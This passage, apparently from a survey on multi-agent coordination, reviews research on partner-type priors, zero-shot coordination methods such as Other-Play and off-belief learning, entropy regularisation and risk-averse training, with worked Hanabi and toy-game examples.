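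However, a near match can be good enough. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), an agent can often identify the true type, or one similar enough, after only a few observations. Designers can also cover more partners without adding types to the list. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019), Albrecht and Stone let types contain numbers that the agent estimates as it plays. For example, a type could be a cook whose walking speed the agent has to estimate. This helps when an unfamiliar partner differs from a listed type only in such numbers, but it would not help if the partner followed a convention that no listed type covers.

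Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that an agent can run during play to compare its partner's actions with those a given type would produce. The test can reveal that every partner type on the agent's list is wrong, but the agent then needs another way to choose its actions.

### Why a quickly corrected prior can still matter

In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, which first appeared in 2015, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested whether the starting weights stop mattering once an agent has seen its partner act. They used 78 repeated games in which two players each choose between two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. The players have the same favourite outcome in 21 of the games and different ones in the other 57.

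In each game, the agent had a list of ten types that included the true one. Some types were evolved decision trees and others were evolved neural networks. The rest tried to lead the agent into a target sequence of joint actions or to follow it there, and some of these punished deviations. The partner was a randomly generated type in games of 100 rounds and one of two simple learners in games of 10,000 rounds.

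The study compared ten priors:

- A uniform prior gave all the types equal weight.
- A random prior gave almost no weight to half of them.
- Four "value" priors favoured types with which optimal play would bring a high payoff to the agent, a high payoff to the partner, a high total or a high product of the two payoffs.
- Four more used the same measures, but chose the weights to limit the expected loss from planning for the wrong type.

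The value priors strongly favoured high-value types because they weighted each type by its value raised to the tenth power. If one type's value was a third higher than another's, it received about 18 times the weight.

The agent often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases after fewer than 20. Even so, the prior affected long-run payoffs in every class of game, type and partner, and many of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the agent's opening moves, which vary with the prior and to which the partner adapts. By the time the agent has identified its partner's type, the two may be in a pattern of play that the agent cannot easily leave. The clearest case is a partner that responds to one deviation by playing safe for the rest of the game.

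The effect could be smaller or larger depending on how far ahead the agent planned. A very short-sighted agent may choose the same opening under every prior, because the types look alike over the next round or two. With a somewhat longer horizon, the agent begins to distinguish between types and act on its prior, but still cannot find a way to repair a mistake. An agent that plans far enough ahead can recognise that its opening was poor and steer its partner towards something better. Planning further ahead takes much more computation, because with two actions per player, the next h rounds can go 4ʰ ways, which is over a million for ten rounds.

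Some priors also had consistent effects. The one that favoured types profitable for the agent tended to give the agent a higher payoff than the uniform prior did. The one that favoured types profitable for the partner raised the partner's payoff, the total payoff and the fairness of the outcome. The random prior made no consistent difference, so concentrating on fewer types was not enough by itself to produce these effects.

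The success of optimistic priors is a little surprising, because equal weights were roughly accurate when the partner was a randomly generated type like the other nine on the list. An agent with unlimited foresight should do best on average with an accurate prior, so the optimistic prior probably made up for limited planning. The true type was also always on the agent's list, an advantage that an agent with specialised beliefs lacks.

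### A prior learned from training partners

Listing the types is impractical in most games. An alternative is meta-learning, in which an agent trains across many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*, each task is a game with a new partner, so the prior is the mix of training partners.

The method, called MeLIBA, trains two networks. The first takes the game so far as input and summarises the partner in a few numbers, each given as a mean and a measure of uncertainty. It learns by predicting the partner's future actions. The second network is the policy. It receives both the summary and the uncertainty, so it can learn when to give up immediate reward for a move that reveals something about the partner.

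One test of this used the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each; if both go straight, they lose 1 each; and if only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. The agent played 13 rounds with one of three partners. Each partner swerved after the agent had swerved a set number of times in a row: one, two or three. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the partner's first swerve reveals its type, and after that to swerve just enough times to make the partner swerve, then go straight. Both MeLIBA and a recurrent agent trained on reward alone learned this strategy.

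In Treasure Hunt, two players cooperate to collect coloured coins and take them to matching banks. Two of the possible partners each stuck to one colour and a third alternated, so the agent did best by working out which coins its partner would leave. MeLIBA scored 10.1, the recurrent agent 7.7, and a policy that could not adapt to its partner 1.3. The recurrent agent's memory contained some information about the partner's type, but the agent, trained on reward alone, made less use of it.

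In both games, the test partners were of the same three types as the training partners. The results therefore show that an agent can learn to use an accurate prior, but not that it can correct a wrong one. MeLIBA may have no suitable summary for a partner with a new convention, because its networks learned what the summary means only for the partners they trained with. This is a risk even though the summary follows a bell curve, which never completely rules out any value. The partners also forgot everything between games, so the agent never faced one that learned from one game to the next.

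### A partner who is learning too

All these methods become less reliable when the partner adapts to the agent. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learning algorithm can cooperate with every adaptive partner. They study endlessly repeated games in which the agent, Alice, knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. Her *adaptive regret* is how much higher her long-run average payoff would have been if she had played the best fixed action from the start, given how Bob would have reacted.

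The first example uses unforgiving partners. Alice has two actions and Bob has three. The pair earn 2 if both play their first action or both play their second, and 1 whenever Bob plays his third. One possible Bob plays his first action until Alice plays her second, then plays his third forever. Another plays his second action until Alice plays her first, then also plays his third forever. Alice learns which Bob she has from her opening move, but if she guessed wrong, the pair will earn 1 a round for the rest of the game. She can do no better than choose at random, which earns an average of 1.5 a round.

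Loftin and Oliehoek then rule out such partners by requiring Bob to be *open-ended*. If Alice commits to one action at any point, her long-run average payoff must approach a value that does not depend on the past. The guarantees for earlier algorithms assumed that Alice could judge an action within a fixed or slowly growing number of rounds. Even some simple learners violate this assumption. In fictitious play, Bob responds to how often Alice has used each action. If she has played her first action for 1,000 rounds, she must play her second for more than 1,000 before he switches to match it.

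Their main theorem concerns a game with N actions in which the pair earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For every learning algorithm Alice might use, and N of at least 3, there is an open-ended Bob with whom

adaptive regret ≥ ½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

where δ can be as small as we like. The guaranteed loss is about 0.06 per round for three actions, 0.32 for ten, and close to 0.5 for very large N.

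The proof chooses Bob's strategy according to whether Alice eventually settles on one action. If she does, Bob plays at random until she has probably settled. After that, he matches her only on the action she was least likely to choose. If she never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with each action and starts matching her only after that. She nearly always leaves too early and earns about 1/N, although staying with any action would eventually have earned her 1. If her algorithm may do either, the proof uses whichever of the two strategies hurts her more.

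This theorem also covers Bayesian learners. It does not contradict the earlier result about correct predictions, because Alice may correctly predict everything Bob does in the game they actually play without finding out what he would have done if she had been more patient.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which Bob's strategy is chosen with full knowledge of Alice's algorithm. A sensible partner would have little reason to use that strategy. If Alice's algorithm might either settle or keep exploring, the Bob in the proof may even be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

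They suggest assuming instead that Bob adapts for a reason. For example, he might use a complicated strategy only if, given his beliefs about Alice, it does better than a simple one. Or he might reason only a limited number of levels deep, responding to fixed strategies at the first level and to people who respond to fixed strategies at the next. They leave designing algorithms with guarantees under such assumptions to future work.

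### Partners with their own aims

So far, Alice and Bob have mostly shared one reward. *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) considers partners whose interests may partly differ. In this model, each agent must do nearly as well as it could have done by responding sensibly to its partner's observed behaviour. Any two members of the group must also reach an outcome about as good as some efficient equilibrium, meaning a stable pair of strategies that no other stable pair improves on for both players. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) applies the same model to agents that talk with people.

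These partners are sensible, but an outsider may still fail with them. The group could begin every game with a "secret code" of moves and cooperate only with players who complete it. Its members would respond sensibly to anyone else, but without trying to reach a good joint outcome.

In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) calculate how much an outsider could learn from recordings of the group. If the code takes five moves and each player has two actions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible exchanges. Suppose these are equally likely and the outsider guesses when it meets a new one. It then fails 97% of the time without recordings and 48% after seeing half of the exchanges.

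The proposed strategy, "imitate-then-commit", needs fewer recordings than copying a whole game. The agent copies the group's opening moves until the pair have reached a good pattern of play, then commits to a suitable mix of its own actions. The partner should end up with nearly as good an outcome as before, because it learns to respond well to whatever it faces. The data required still grows exponentially, but with the length of the opening rather than the whole game. The agent therefore does most of the correction to its prior before the game, using evidence about the people or programs it will meet.

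#### Choosing a prior when the other side has one too

Developers who build agents separately face the prior selection problem: several priors may be reasonable, and agents that start with different ones can coordinate badly. In Cat and Dog, suppose Alice is 90% sure that Bob will read the light as she intends, and she expects him to guess. She signals, because she expects an average of 8 points from signalling and 5 from removing the wall. But Bob gives each code a probability of ½, so he quits for 0.5. Each makes the best choice given their own prior, yet they score at least 4.5 points less than they could have.

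The consequences can be worse when interests conflict. Suppose a target would lose 3 by giving in to a threatener's demand and 10 if it were punished for refusing. The target should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed to its threat is above 30%. Suppose also that the threatener is committed and believes the target puts this chance at 50%, but the target puts it at 20%. The threatener makes its demand, the target refuses, and the punishment follows, which is bad for both. This would not have happened if they had shared either estimate and both had known it. At 50%, the target would have given in, and at 20%, the threatener would have expected a refusal and made no demand.

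For a single agent, the difficulty is ignorance about its partner. If it had a well-specified belief, one that gave accurate probabilities to its partner's possible policies, it could choose the best response. But it is hard for both agents to have such beliefs at once. Bob's policy depends on his beliefs about Alice, so an accurate belief about Bob must include his belief about her, which includes her belief about him. Loftin and Oliehoek describe this circular dependence as difficult to satisfy.

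Game theorists usually avoid this circularity by assuming that all players start with a common prior. Agents with different priors can also have well-defined beliefs about each other's beliefs if they agree on a set of possible situations before they meet.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition that the truth must have positive probability is often called a *grain of truth*. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that Bayesian agents can satisfy it even when their partners are equally powerful Bayesian agents. The construction relies on a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this work, but concedes that it is hard to justify assuming that every player uses the same oracle, which is still a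 form of prior agreement.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles, but its agents predict their own actions as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar partner will do. It can therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. This could be useful between copies of one model, but an agent that overestimated its similarity to a partner would make much the same mistake as a self-play agent that expects a stranger to share its conventions.

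#### Evidence that fits two explanations

An agent may also be unable to correct its prior because two types behave identically in everything it has seen. Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives an example based on the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share s of some money, and a responder either accepts or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Offers below 0.4 count as unfair. The responder accepts an unfair offer only if

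s > F + I

where F is how much it dislikes unfair treatment and I is what it expects to gain later from a reputation for refusing.

Suppose the true values are F = 0.15 and I = 0.05, and the proposer also considers the reverse, F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. The sum is 0.2 in both cases, so the two types accept the same offers. Every likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the proposer's prior stays the same however many games it observes.

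The proposer then plays a single game that both sides know will not be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder accepts anything above 0.15. If the proposer assigns 90% probability to the wrong type, an offer just above 0.05 seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, slightly more than the 0.85 it would keep by making a safe offer. The responder rejects it and both get nothing. With equal prior odds, the proposer would have made the safe offer.

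The example depends on its exact numbers, since the mistake occurs only if the wrong type has a probability above about 89.5%, and Clifton acknowledges having picked an unfavourable prior. Whatever the numbers, though, more data from the old situation cannot help if the types differ only in the new one. Clifton adds that the problem is likely to be worse among agents that model each other, because there are more explanations to consider and an agent may deliberately hide its type.

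### Learning to infer a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence that varied partners can teach an agent to infer whom it is playing. The agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

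A learning agent played half its training games with another learning agent and half with randomly generated partners. Each random partner had five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the game so far. It adapted through its recurrent memory while its weights stayed fixed, which is called *in-context* learning.

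With this mixed pool, learning agents came to cooperate with each other. This happened with a standard reinforcement learning method, A2C, and with a new one that predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted results. The researchers ran ten seeds and also removed parts of the set-up:

| Training set-up | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Mixed pool, partner's identity hidden | Cooperation |
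| Only other learning agents | Mutual defection |
| Mixed pool, partner's identity revealed | Mutual defection |

The agents in the last row had accurate information about what kind of partner they faced, and they cooperated less, which is a reason for caution about the reply discussed above. Where interests differ, knowing one's partner may only make it easier to choose the selfish best response.

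Weis and colleagues trained agents in stages to explain the cooperation. An agent trained only with the random partners learned to identify each one and respond in its own best interest. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making cooperation the other player's best response while keeping the larger share of the reward. With A2C, the extorting agent received a reward of about 1.25 per round, more than it would have received from mutual cooperation. When two extorting agents then trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

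In this account, the agents cooperate because each adapts to its partner and can therefore be influenced. The experiment does not show that they could cooperate with learning agents from another training run, since the tested pairs had learned together. The last stage was also unreliable with A2C. Pairs of extorting agents moved towards cooperation at first, but with some seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

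## Can agents be trained to assume less about their partners?

Agents lose points while correcting a wrong belief during play, so several training methods try to prevent the narrow belief from forming. They change what an agent can assume about its partner during training, so that fewer arbitrary choices can differ between separate runs.

### Relabelling the partner

Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps self-play but stops the two players from sharing labels. At the start of each training game, each player receives a randomly chosen symmetry φ of the game, and from then on sees and acts through that relabelling. Two Hanabi players who had agreed that a blue hint means "play" would find that one player's blue is the other's red. Training maximises

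J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels changed. In effect, the agent trains with every relabelled version of its partner.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers at the same time. If both pull the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they receive nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1. A second run has a 1 in 9 chance of settling on the same lever, so cross-play averages 0.11.

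Under Other-Play, relabelling can turn any of the nine levers into any other. A player who always pulls "lever 3" meets partners whose lever 3 may be any of the nine, so the habit earns 0.11 on average in training too. The 0.9 lever is never relabelled because its payoff is different, so pulling it is the best policy, and every run can find it. In the experiment, Other-Play agents scored 0.9 both in training and with independently trained partners. In Cat and Dog, relabelling reverses the light code half the time, so removing the wall becomes the best choice.

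In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. They trained twelve agents with each method:

| Training method | Own partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra task in which the agent learns to tell whether each of its cards is playable or can be discarded. On its own, it helped slightly more than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to rely on literal information. In the test with board game players described earlier, two people played each deck, one with each bot. The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

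Permuting colours does not rule out every private code. One Other-Play agent used *any* colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colours leaves this convention unchanged, so training did not discourage it. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs, but agents with more complicated networks learned different conventions of this kind, and their cross-play scores were lower.

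### More than one best answer

Hu and colleagues argued that if two designers cannot share labels, they can do no better than both using Other-Play. The argument assumes that the Other-Play objective has a single best policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the objective may have several best policies that are incompatible with each other.

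Their example has two levers and two rounds. The players each earn 1 in a round if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round. They cannot agree on a lever in advance, so they begin at random. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan earns an average of 0.5 over the two rounds, because half the time the players match in the first round and so earn another 1 in the second, and the other payoffs average out to zero. But if one player plans to repeat and the other plans to switch, every match in the first round is followed by a mismatch, and they average −0.5.

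Relabelling the levers cannot distinguish the two plans, since "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing whatever the levers are called. In the experiments, agents learned to repeat in some runs and to switch in others. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a similar mismatch between runs, rather than poor optimisation, may explain the gap of about 8 points between self-play and cross-play for the basic Other-Play agents in Hanabi.

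They also propose a remedy in which each designer trains up to 32 policies, scores them with a randomly initialised neural network that all the designers share, and keeps the policy with the highest score. This brought cross-play scores close to the best possible value in both test games, and they prove that the method is optimal for the problem as they formalised it. They regard its optimality as a fault in the formalisation, because sharing an arbitrary scoring network is a prior agreement between designers, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to exclude.

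Treutlein and colleagues would instead let designers share only high-level ideas, such as a general preference for simple plans, which would favour repeating over switching. Each designer would also write their own code, a condition that Wolski and colleagues approximated in their Yokai tests.

### When nobody has listed the symmetries

A designer can list Hanabi's colour permutations by hand, but the symmetries of other tasks may be unknown and very hard to compute. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) learn symmetries from play instead. They count a relabelling as a symmetry if it turns the best self-play policies into equally good ones, even if it changes the rules of the game.

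Suppose two players earn 1 immediately if they both choose the first action, and 1 a step later if they both choose the second. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. But the two conventions earn the same total reward and are equally arbitrary, so an agent should be prepared for both. The learned class includes this swap, which Other-Play with the true symmetries would miss.

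The researchers find such relabellings by training self-play policies and then using gradient descent to search for transformations that preserve the policies' scores, which requires no description of the game's rules. They report that independently trained agents coordinated better with this method than with Other-Play using the true symmetries.

The class of relabellings can be too small or too large. Other-Play is just self-play if the class contains only the trivial relabelling. If it contains every possible transformation of a policy, the agent prepares for partners who might do anything and becomes a best response to a random player. The learned relabellings are only approximate, and Forkel and colleagues note that the search may not find all of a game's true symmetries.

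### Reading past moves as if they were random

Off-belief learning leaves the labels alone and changes how an agent interprets moves. Hu and colleagues use two policies: a reference policy π₀, which they fix in advance, and a policy π₁, which the agent learns. The agent chooses each action as if everyone had followed π₀ up to now and everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value of a history τⁱ is then

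V(τⁱ) = average of V^π₁(τ) over full histories τ drawn from B_π₀(τ | τⁱ)

where V^π₁(τ) is the expected reward if play continues from τ under π₁. In Hanabi, training works as follows:

1. The researchers train a belief model on games played by π₀. Given what a player has seen, the model can draw a plausible hand for that player.
2. In a new training game, the player whose turn it is chooses an action.
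3. The belief model draws a fictitious hand for this player, and the program applies the action both to the real game and to a copy of it containing the fictitious hand.
4. In the copy, the partner replies using the current version of π₁.
5. The rewards in the copy, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn there, become the number that the network learns to predict for this action.
6. The real game continues with the action the player chose.

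Suppose the real partner has started hinting at red cards only when they are playable. The fictitious hands come from π₀, so they do not reflect this habit, and a player gains nothing in training by acting on it.

If π₀ acts at random, every action is equally likely whatever the partner can see, so the policy factor cancels out and leaves the grounded belief. An agent told that a card is red still knows it is red, but infers nothing more from the hint. Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ approaches the best policy that uses only grounded information as its randomness shrinks to zero.

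The split between past and future matters, because an agent that simply learned the best response to a random partner would also expect that partner to *continue* acting at random. In Cat and Dog, this changes what Alice should do:

| What Alice expects from Bob | Use the light | Remove the wall | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses among his three options at random | 0.17 | −4.83 | 1 |
| He ignores the light but acts sensibly on what he sees | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
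| He knows her code | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The first row describes the lowest level of a *cognitive hierarchy*, an older approach in which each level is a best response to the levels below. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Alice quit at that level, and at higher levels the agents immediately adopted arbitrary light codes. The second row describes off-belief learning. In all ten runs, the agents removed the wall and earned 5 with every partner.

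#### Why every run gives the same answer

Off-belief learning with a random reference policy breaks the feedback that turned small biases in Alice's behaviour into codes based on the light. How Bob interprets the light no longer depends on what Alice has been doing, so he has no reason to respond to her bias and she gains nothing from having one.

The general proof works backwards from the end of the game. The reference policy fixes the agent's beliefs at the last move, so each available action has a definite value Q. The rule

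π₁(a | τⁱ) ∝ exp(Q(a | τⁱ) / T)

turns these values into probabilities, with a small positive temperature T that makes equally good actions equally likely. With the last move settled, the values at the move before it are also definite, and so on back to the start. The random seed plays no part, although in practice networks only approximate this solution.

The proof requires players to take turns. If they act simultaneously in a single round, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is identical to self-play. Designers can instead have the players move one at a time and hide the first move from the second player, but the order they choose may affect the result.

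The method still fails in the ten-lever game when the players move one after the other. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so it expects 0.1 from a lever with a reward of 1 and only 0.09 from the distinct lever. With a low temperature, it picks one of the nine levers with a reward of 1. The first player anticipates this and does the same, so they average 0.11. Other-Play scores 0.9 because both players choose the distinct lever, the only one they could have agreed on.

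### Putting some inference back

Grounded play ignores useful information when a partner's choices reflect what the partner knows. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy. The level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a sensible player who uses only literal information. If its partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent can infer that the partner probably knows of a reason against it. Level 3 uses level 2 as its reference, and so on. Each level scores at least as well in self-play as its reference, apart from a possible loss that shrinks as the temperature falls. Because each level has a unique solution, cross-play should improve at the same rate.

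The table gives each method's average score over five runs, except for self-play, where Hu and colleagues reused their twelve earlier agents. Rank Bot and Color Bot are reinforcement-learning agents that rely mainly on rank hints and colour hints, respectively, and Clone Bot imitates people.

| Method | Own partner | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
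| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how well agents can play Hanabi without conventions. These agents knew both the colour and rank of over 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of another 28%, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour. Three further levels of inference added only about 3 points in self-play.

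Scores with Clone Bot rose mostly between levels 1 and 2. Scores with Rank Bot fell after level 2, while scores with Color Bot kept rising. Conventions that every run shares can therefore still suit some partners better than others. Other-Play's high score with Rank Bot is little evidence of how well it plays with strangers, because Rank Bot came from one of the Other-Play runs. In three-player Hanabi, level 2 did best with the human-like program, scoring 14.09 compared with 12.18 for Other-Play.

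Off-belief learning doesn't need a list of symmetries, but it needs a simulator that can start from any fictitious state and play on, and a belief model that stays accurate in positions the reference policy rarely reaches. *Off-Team Learning* addresses the second requirement. Training also takes a lot of computation. Forkel and colleagues needed more than 240 hours on one graphics processor to train a single seed to level 6 in two-player Hanabi. Ordinary self-play with a strong entropy bonus took just over 40 hours and scored slightly higher in inter-seed cross-play.

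### Why randomness protects symmetry

The entropy bonus described earlier keeps small biases from growing into codes. Forkel and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough weight on the bonus, the resulting policy respects every symmetry of the game, even if nobody knows what the symmetries are. This follows from uniqueness. A symmetry leaves the game unchanged, so if training can converge to a policy, it can also converge to the relabelled version of that policy. If training can converge to only one policy, the two versions must be the same.

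Such a policy may be too random to score well, so Forkel and colleagues make it *greedy* after training, meaning that it always takes its most probable action. This works because, at the resting point, the policy ranks actions by their expected reward, however close their probabilities are. In Hanabi, agents trained with different weights were almost perfectly compatible if both weights were high and fairly similar, so two designers need not agree on an exact weight. In some Overcooked kitchens, greedy agents' cross-play scores were still improving at a weight of 0.5, while the earlier studies that Forkel and colleagues knew of had used at most 0.1.

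The cost appears when good play depends on a partner being reliable *during* training. In Forkel and colleagues' Cat and Dog, both players can quit for 1. With a weight of 8, a Bob who can see the animal names it correctly 71% of the time, quits 23% of the time and is wrong 6% of the time. That averages about 6.8 points before the cost of removing the wall:

| Cost of removing the wall | Alice's average during training | Average if Bob were reliable | What Alice learns |
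|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 7 | Remove the wall |
| 8 | −1.2 | 2 | Quit for 1 |

Making the policies greedy afterwards doesn't help in the second case, because Alice already prefers to quit. Larger weights make Bob even less reliable, and smaller ones bring the private codes back. Forkel and colleagues found this pattern in their experiment, and something similar may explain why no useful weight closed the gap in Yokai.

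The form of the entropy bonus also matters. Some methods add entropy to the reward itself, so agents value reaching situations in which they will have many options. In the earlier game, two players earn 2 by agreeing on the first or second action, or a safe 1 if either chooses the third. If earning 2 also led to an extra round with ten meaningless actions, agents that seek future entropy would have a new reason to settle on one of the risky conventions, and a larger entropy weight would strengthen that reason. Forkel and colleagues' theorem covers only the more common version, which rewards randomness at the current step.

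### Planning for a partner who does less

An agent can also expect too much work from its partner. Suppose both players receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them does a job, and each player who does it loses 0.4. If Alice always works, Bob does best to rest, and the arrangement with their roles swapped is equally stable. Training settles on one of these two arrangements. If two agents that have learned to rest are later paired, neither does the job.

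Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, address this by having each agent plan for a partner somewhat worse than the one it has. Instead of its expected reward U, the agent maximises

minimum over p of [ U(π, p) + (1/τ) × KL(p, partner's policy) ]

Here p is the policy of an imagined adversary that acts in the partner's place, and the KL divergence measures how far p departs from the partner's real policy. The number τ sets the degree of risk aversion. When τ is near zero, the adversary has to copy the partner, and as τ grows, the adversary can do almost anything.

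For example, suppose Bob reads Alice's light correctly 95% of the time and always names an animal he can see. Signalling is worth 9 on average, so an ordinary Alice prefers it to the 5 she gets by removing the wall. At τ = 0.2, the formula values signalling at only about 3.5, so she removes the wall. But if Bob never misread her in training, signalling would keep its full value of 10 at any finite τ, because the penalty for an action the partner never takes is infinite. This resembles a partner type with a prior probability of zero. The method therefore requires the partner's policy to stay somewhat random, and the general objective includes an entropy bonus.

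Qu and colleagues prove that risk aversion limits free-riding in two-player symmetric games. If the level of risk aversion, τ, exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and the entropy weight, the players' effort costs differ by at most δ in every equilibrium. In another class of games, risk aversion also raises the shared reward. In one example, two robots must push an object a distance of 1, and each bears its own effort cost. Without risk aversion, each supplies a third of the push needed, although both would be better off if each supplied 0.4. A moderate τ brings them to 0.4, and a larger one makes them work too hard.

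In practice, the researchers train a real adversary alongside each agent. They compared the method with ordinary independent training, using the same number of interactions with the environment:

- In a small Overcooked-style kitchen with private costs for moving and colliding, ordinary agents learned to free-ride in all 30 seeds. Risk-averse agents shared the work, earned more, and did about as well with partners from other seeds as with their own.
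- In a chasing game, risk-averse agents gave up a little training performance but lost much less with a new teammate or a new runner.
- In a simulated warehouse, agents trained in teams of four. In teams of ten, the risk-averse agents delivered more goods, partly because they collided less.
- In debates about school mathematics problems, pairs of language models of different sizes both reached the right answer more often, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points.

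Qu and colleagues also found that an entropy bonus alone did not remove free-riding. Their results support using risk aversion when agents must settle who does the work, but they are weaker evidence that it helps when agents' signals clash. Once a partner's code is firmly established, an adversary that has to stay near that partner's policy has little room to try the opposite code.

### When the agents know different games

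Most of these methods assume that both designers train in the same game. The distinct lever helps only if both players know which lever it is. If one designer's simulator mistakenly gives all ten levers a reward of 1, that designer's agent has no reason to prefer any of them. When its partner pulls the 0.9 lever, the two match one time in ten, for an average reward of 0.09.

The game has to be what game theorists call *common knowledge*, meaning that both agents know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption. Each agent sees its own inaccurate version of the game, but both know which games are likely and how inaccurate each agent's version tends to be.

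They turn this back into an ordinary coordination problem by treating the true game as a hidden part of the state and each agent's version as a private observation. Existing methods, including Other-Play, can then train agents on the enlarged game. In their main test, two agents choose among three levers whose payoffs vary around 5, and they lose 2 if they choose differently. Each agent sees the payoffs with random errors, so one that pulls the lever that looks best may choose a different lever from its partner.

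Agents trained on one known level of error coordinated well at that level. But when one agent had more accurate information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Training across many error levels fixed this problem in a 16-round version of the game. An agent with perfect information and a partner with very poor information scored about as well as two perfectly informed agents, because the partner could watch the informed agent and follow it. Training across many error levels made little difference in a single-round game, where the partner had no chance to watch first.

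The agents also coped when they were somewhat wrong about the size of each other's errors. However, the broader training did not help much if only one of the two agents had received it, which limits its value to a designer who does not know how the other agent was trained.

### What agents lose by avoiding conventions

People who play together often form useful conventions partway through a game, an ability that Hu and colleagues acknowledge off-belief learning does not capture. A repeated version of Cat and Dog, with no wall or options to quit, shows why. Suppose Bob sees the animal after each round, and Alice turns the light on for every cat in 100 rounds. If Bob's reference policy is random, he still gives each animal a probability of ½ when the light comes on again. He is in effect certain that Alice acts at random, so he treats her consistency as coincidence. Adding levels does not help,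 because if neither player can gain from the light at level 1, the reference policy at level 2 is also random.

A Bob who was *unsure* which code Alice used would behave the same way in the first round but would know the code by the second. Other-Play can teach him this because each relabelling lasts for the whole game. It does not solve the repeat-or-switch problem, since Alice could also learn to reverse her code every round, but it still allows conventions to form during play.

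*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured how quickly Hanabi agents adapt when they continue training with a new partner. Its measure, *adaptation regret*, adds up the difference between the best-response score and the agent's score over the adaptation period. Off-belief agents scored poorly at first with self-play partners trained by other methods, and needed millions of samples to adapt. In most cases, simple agents trained by independent Q-learning, which treats the partner as part of the environment, adapted just as quickly. The comparison does not measure adaptation within a game, but it shows that good zero-shot coordination need not make later learning faster.

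Nekoei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people scored equally well with a hand-written Hanabi agent and an Other-Play agent but strongly preferred the hand-written one, complaining of a lack of trust and mutual understanding with the Other-Play agent. Nekoei and colleagues expect that agents able to adapt would come to play more like their human partners, but they did not test this with people. In their own experiments, the speed of adaptation depended most on the learning rate, the batch size and settings that made the training data more varied, such as the number of games running in parallel.

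## Does training with more varied partners and settings widen beliefs?

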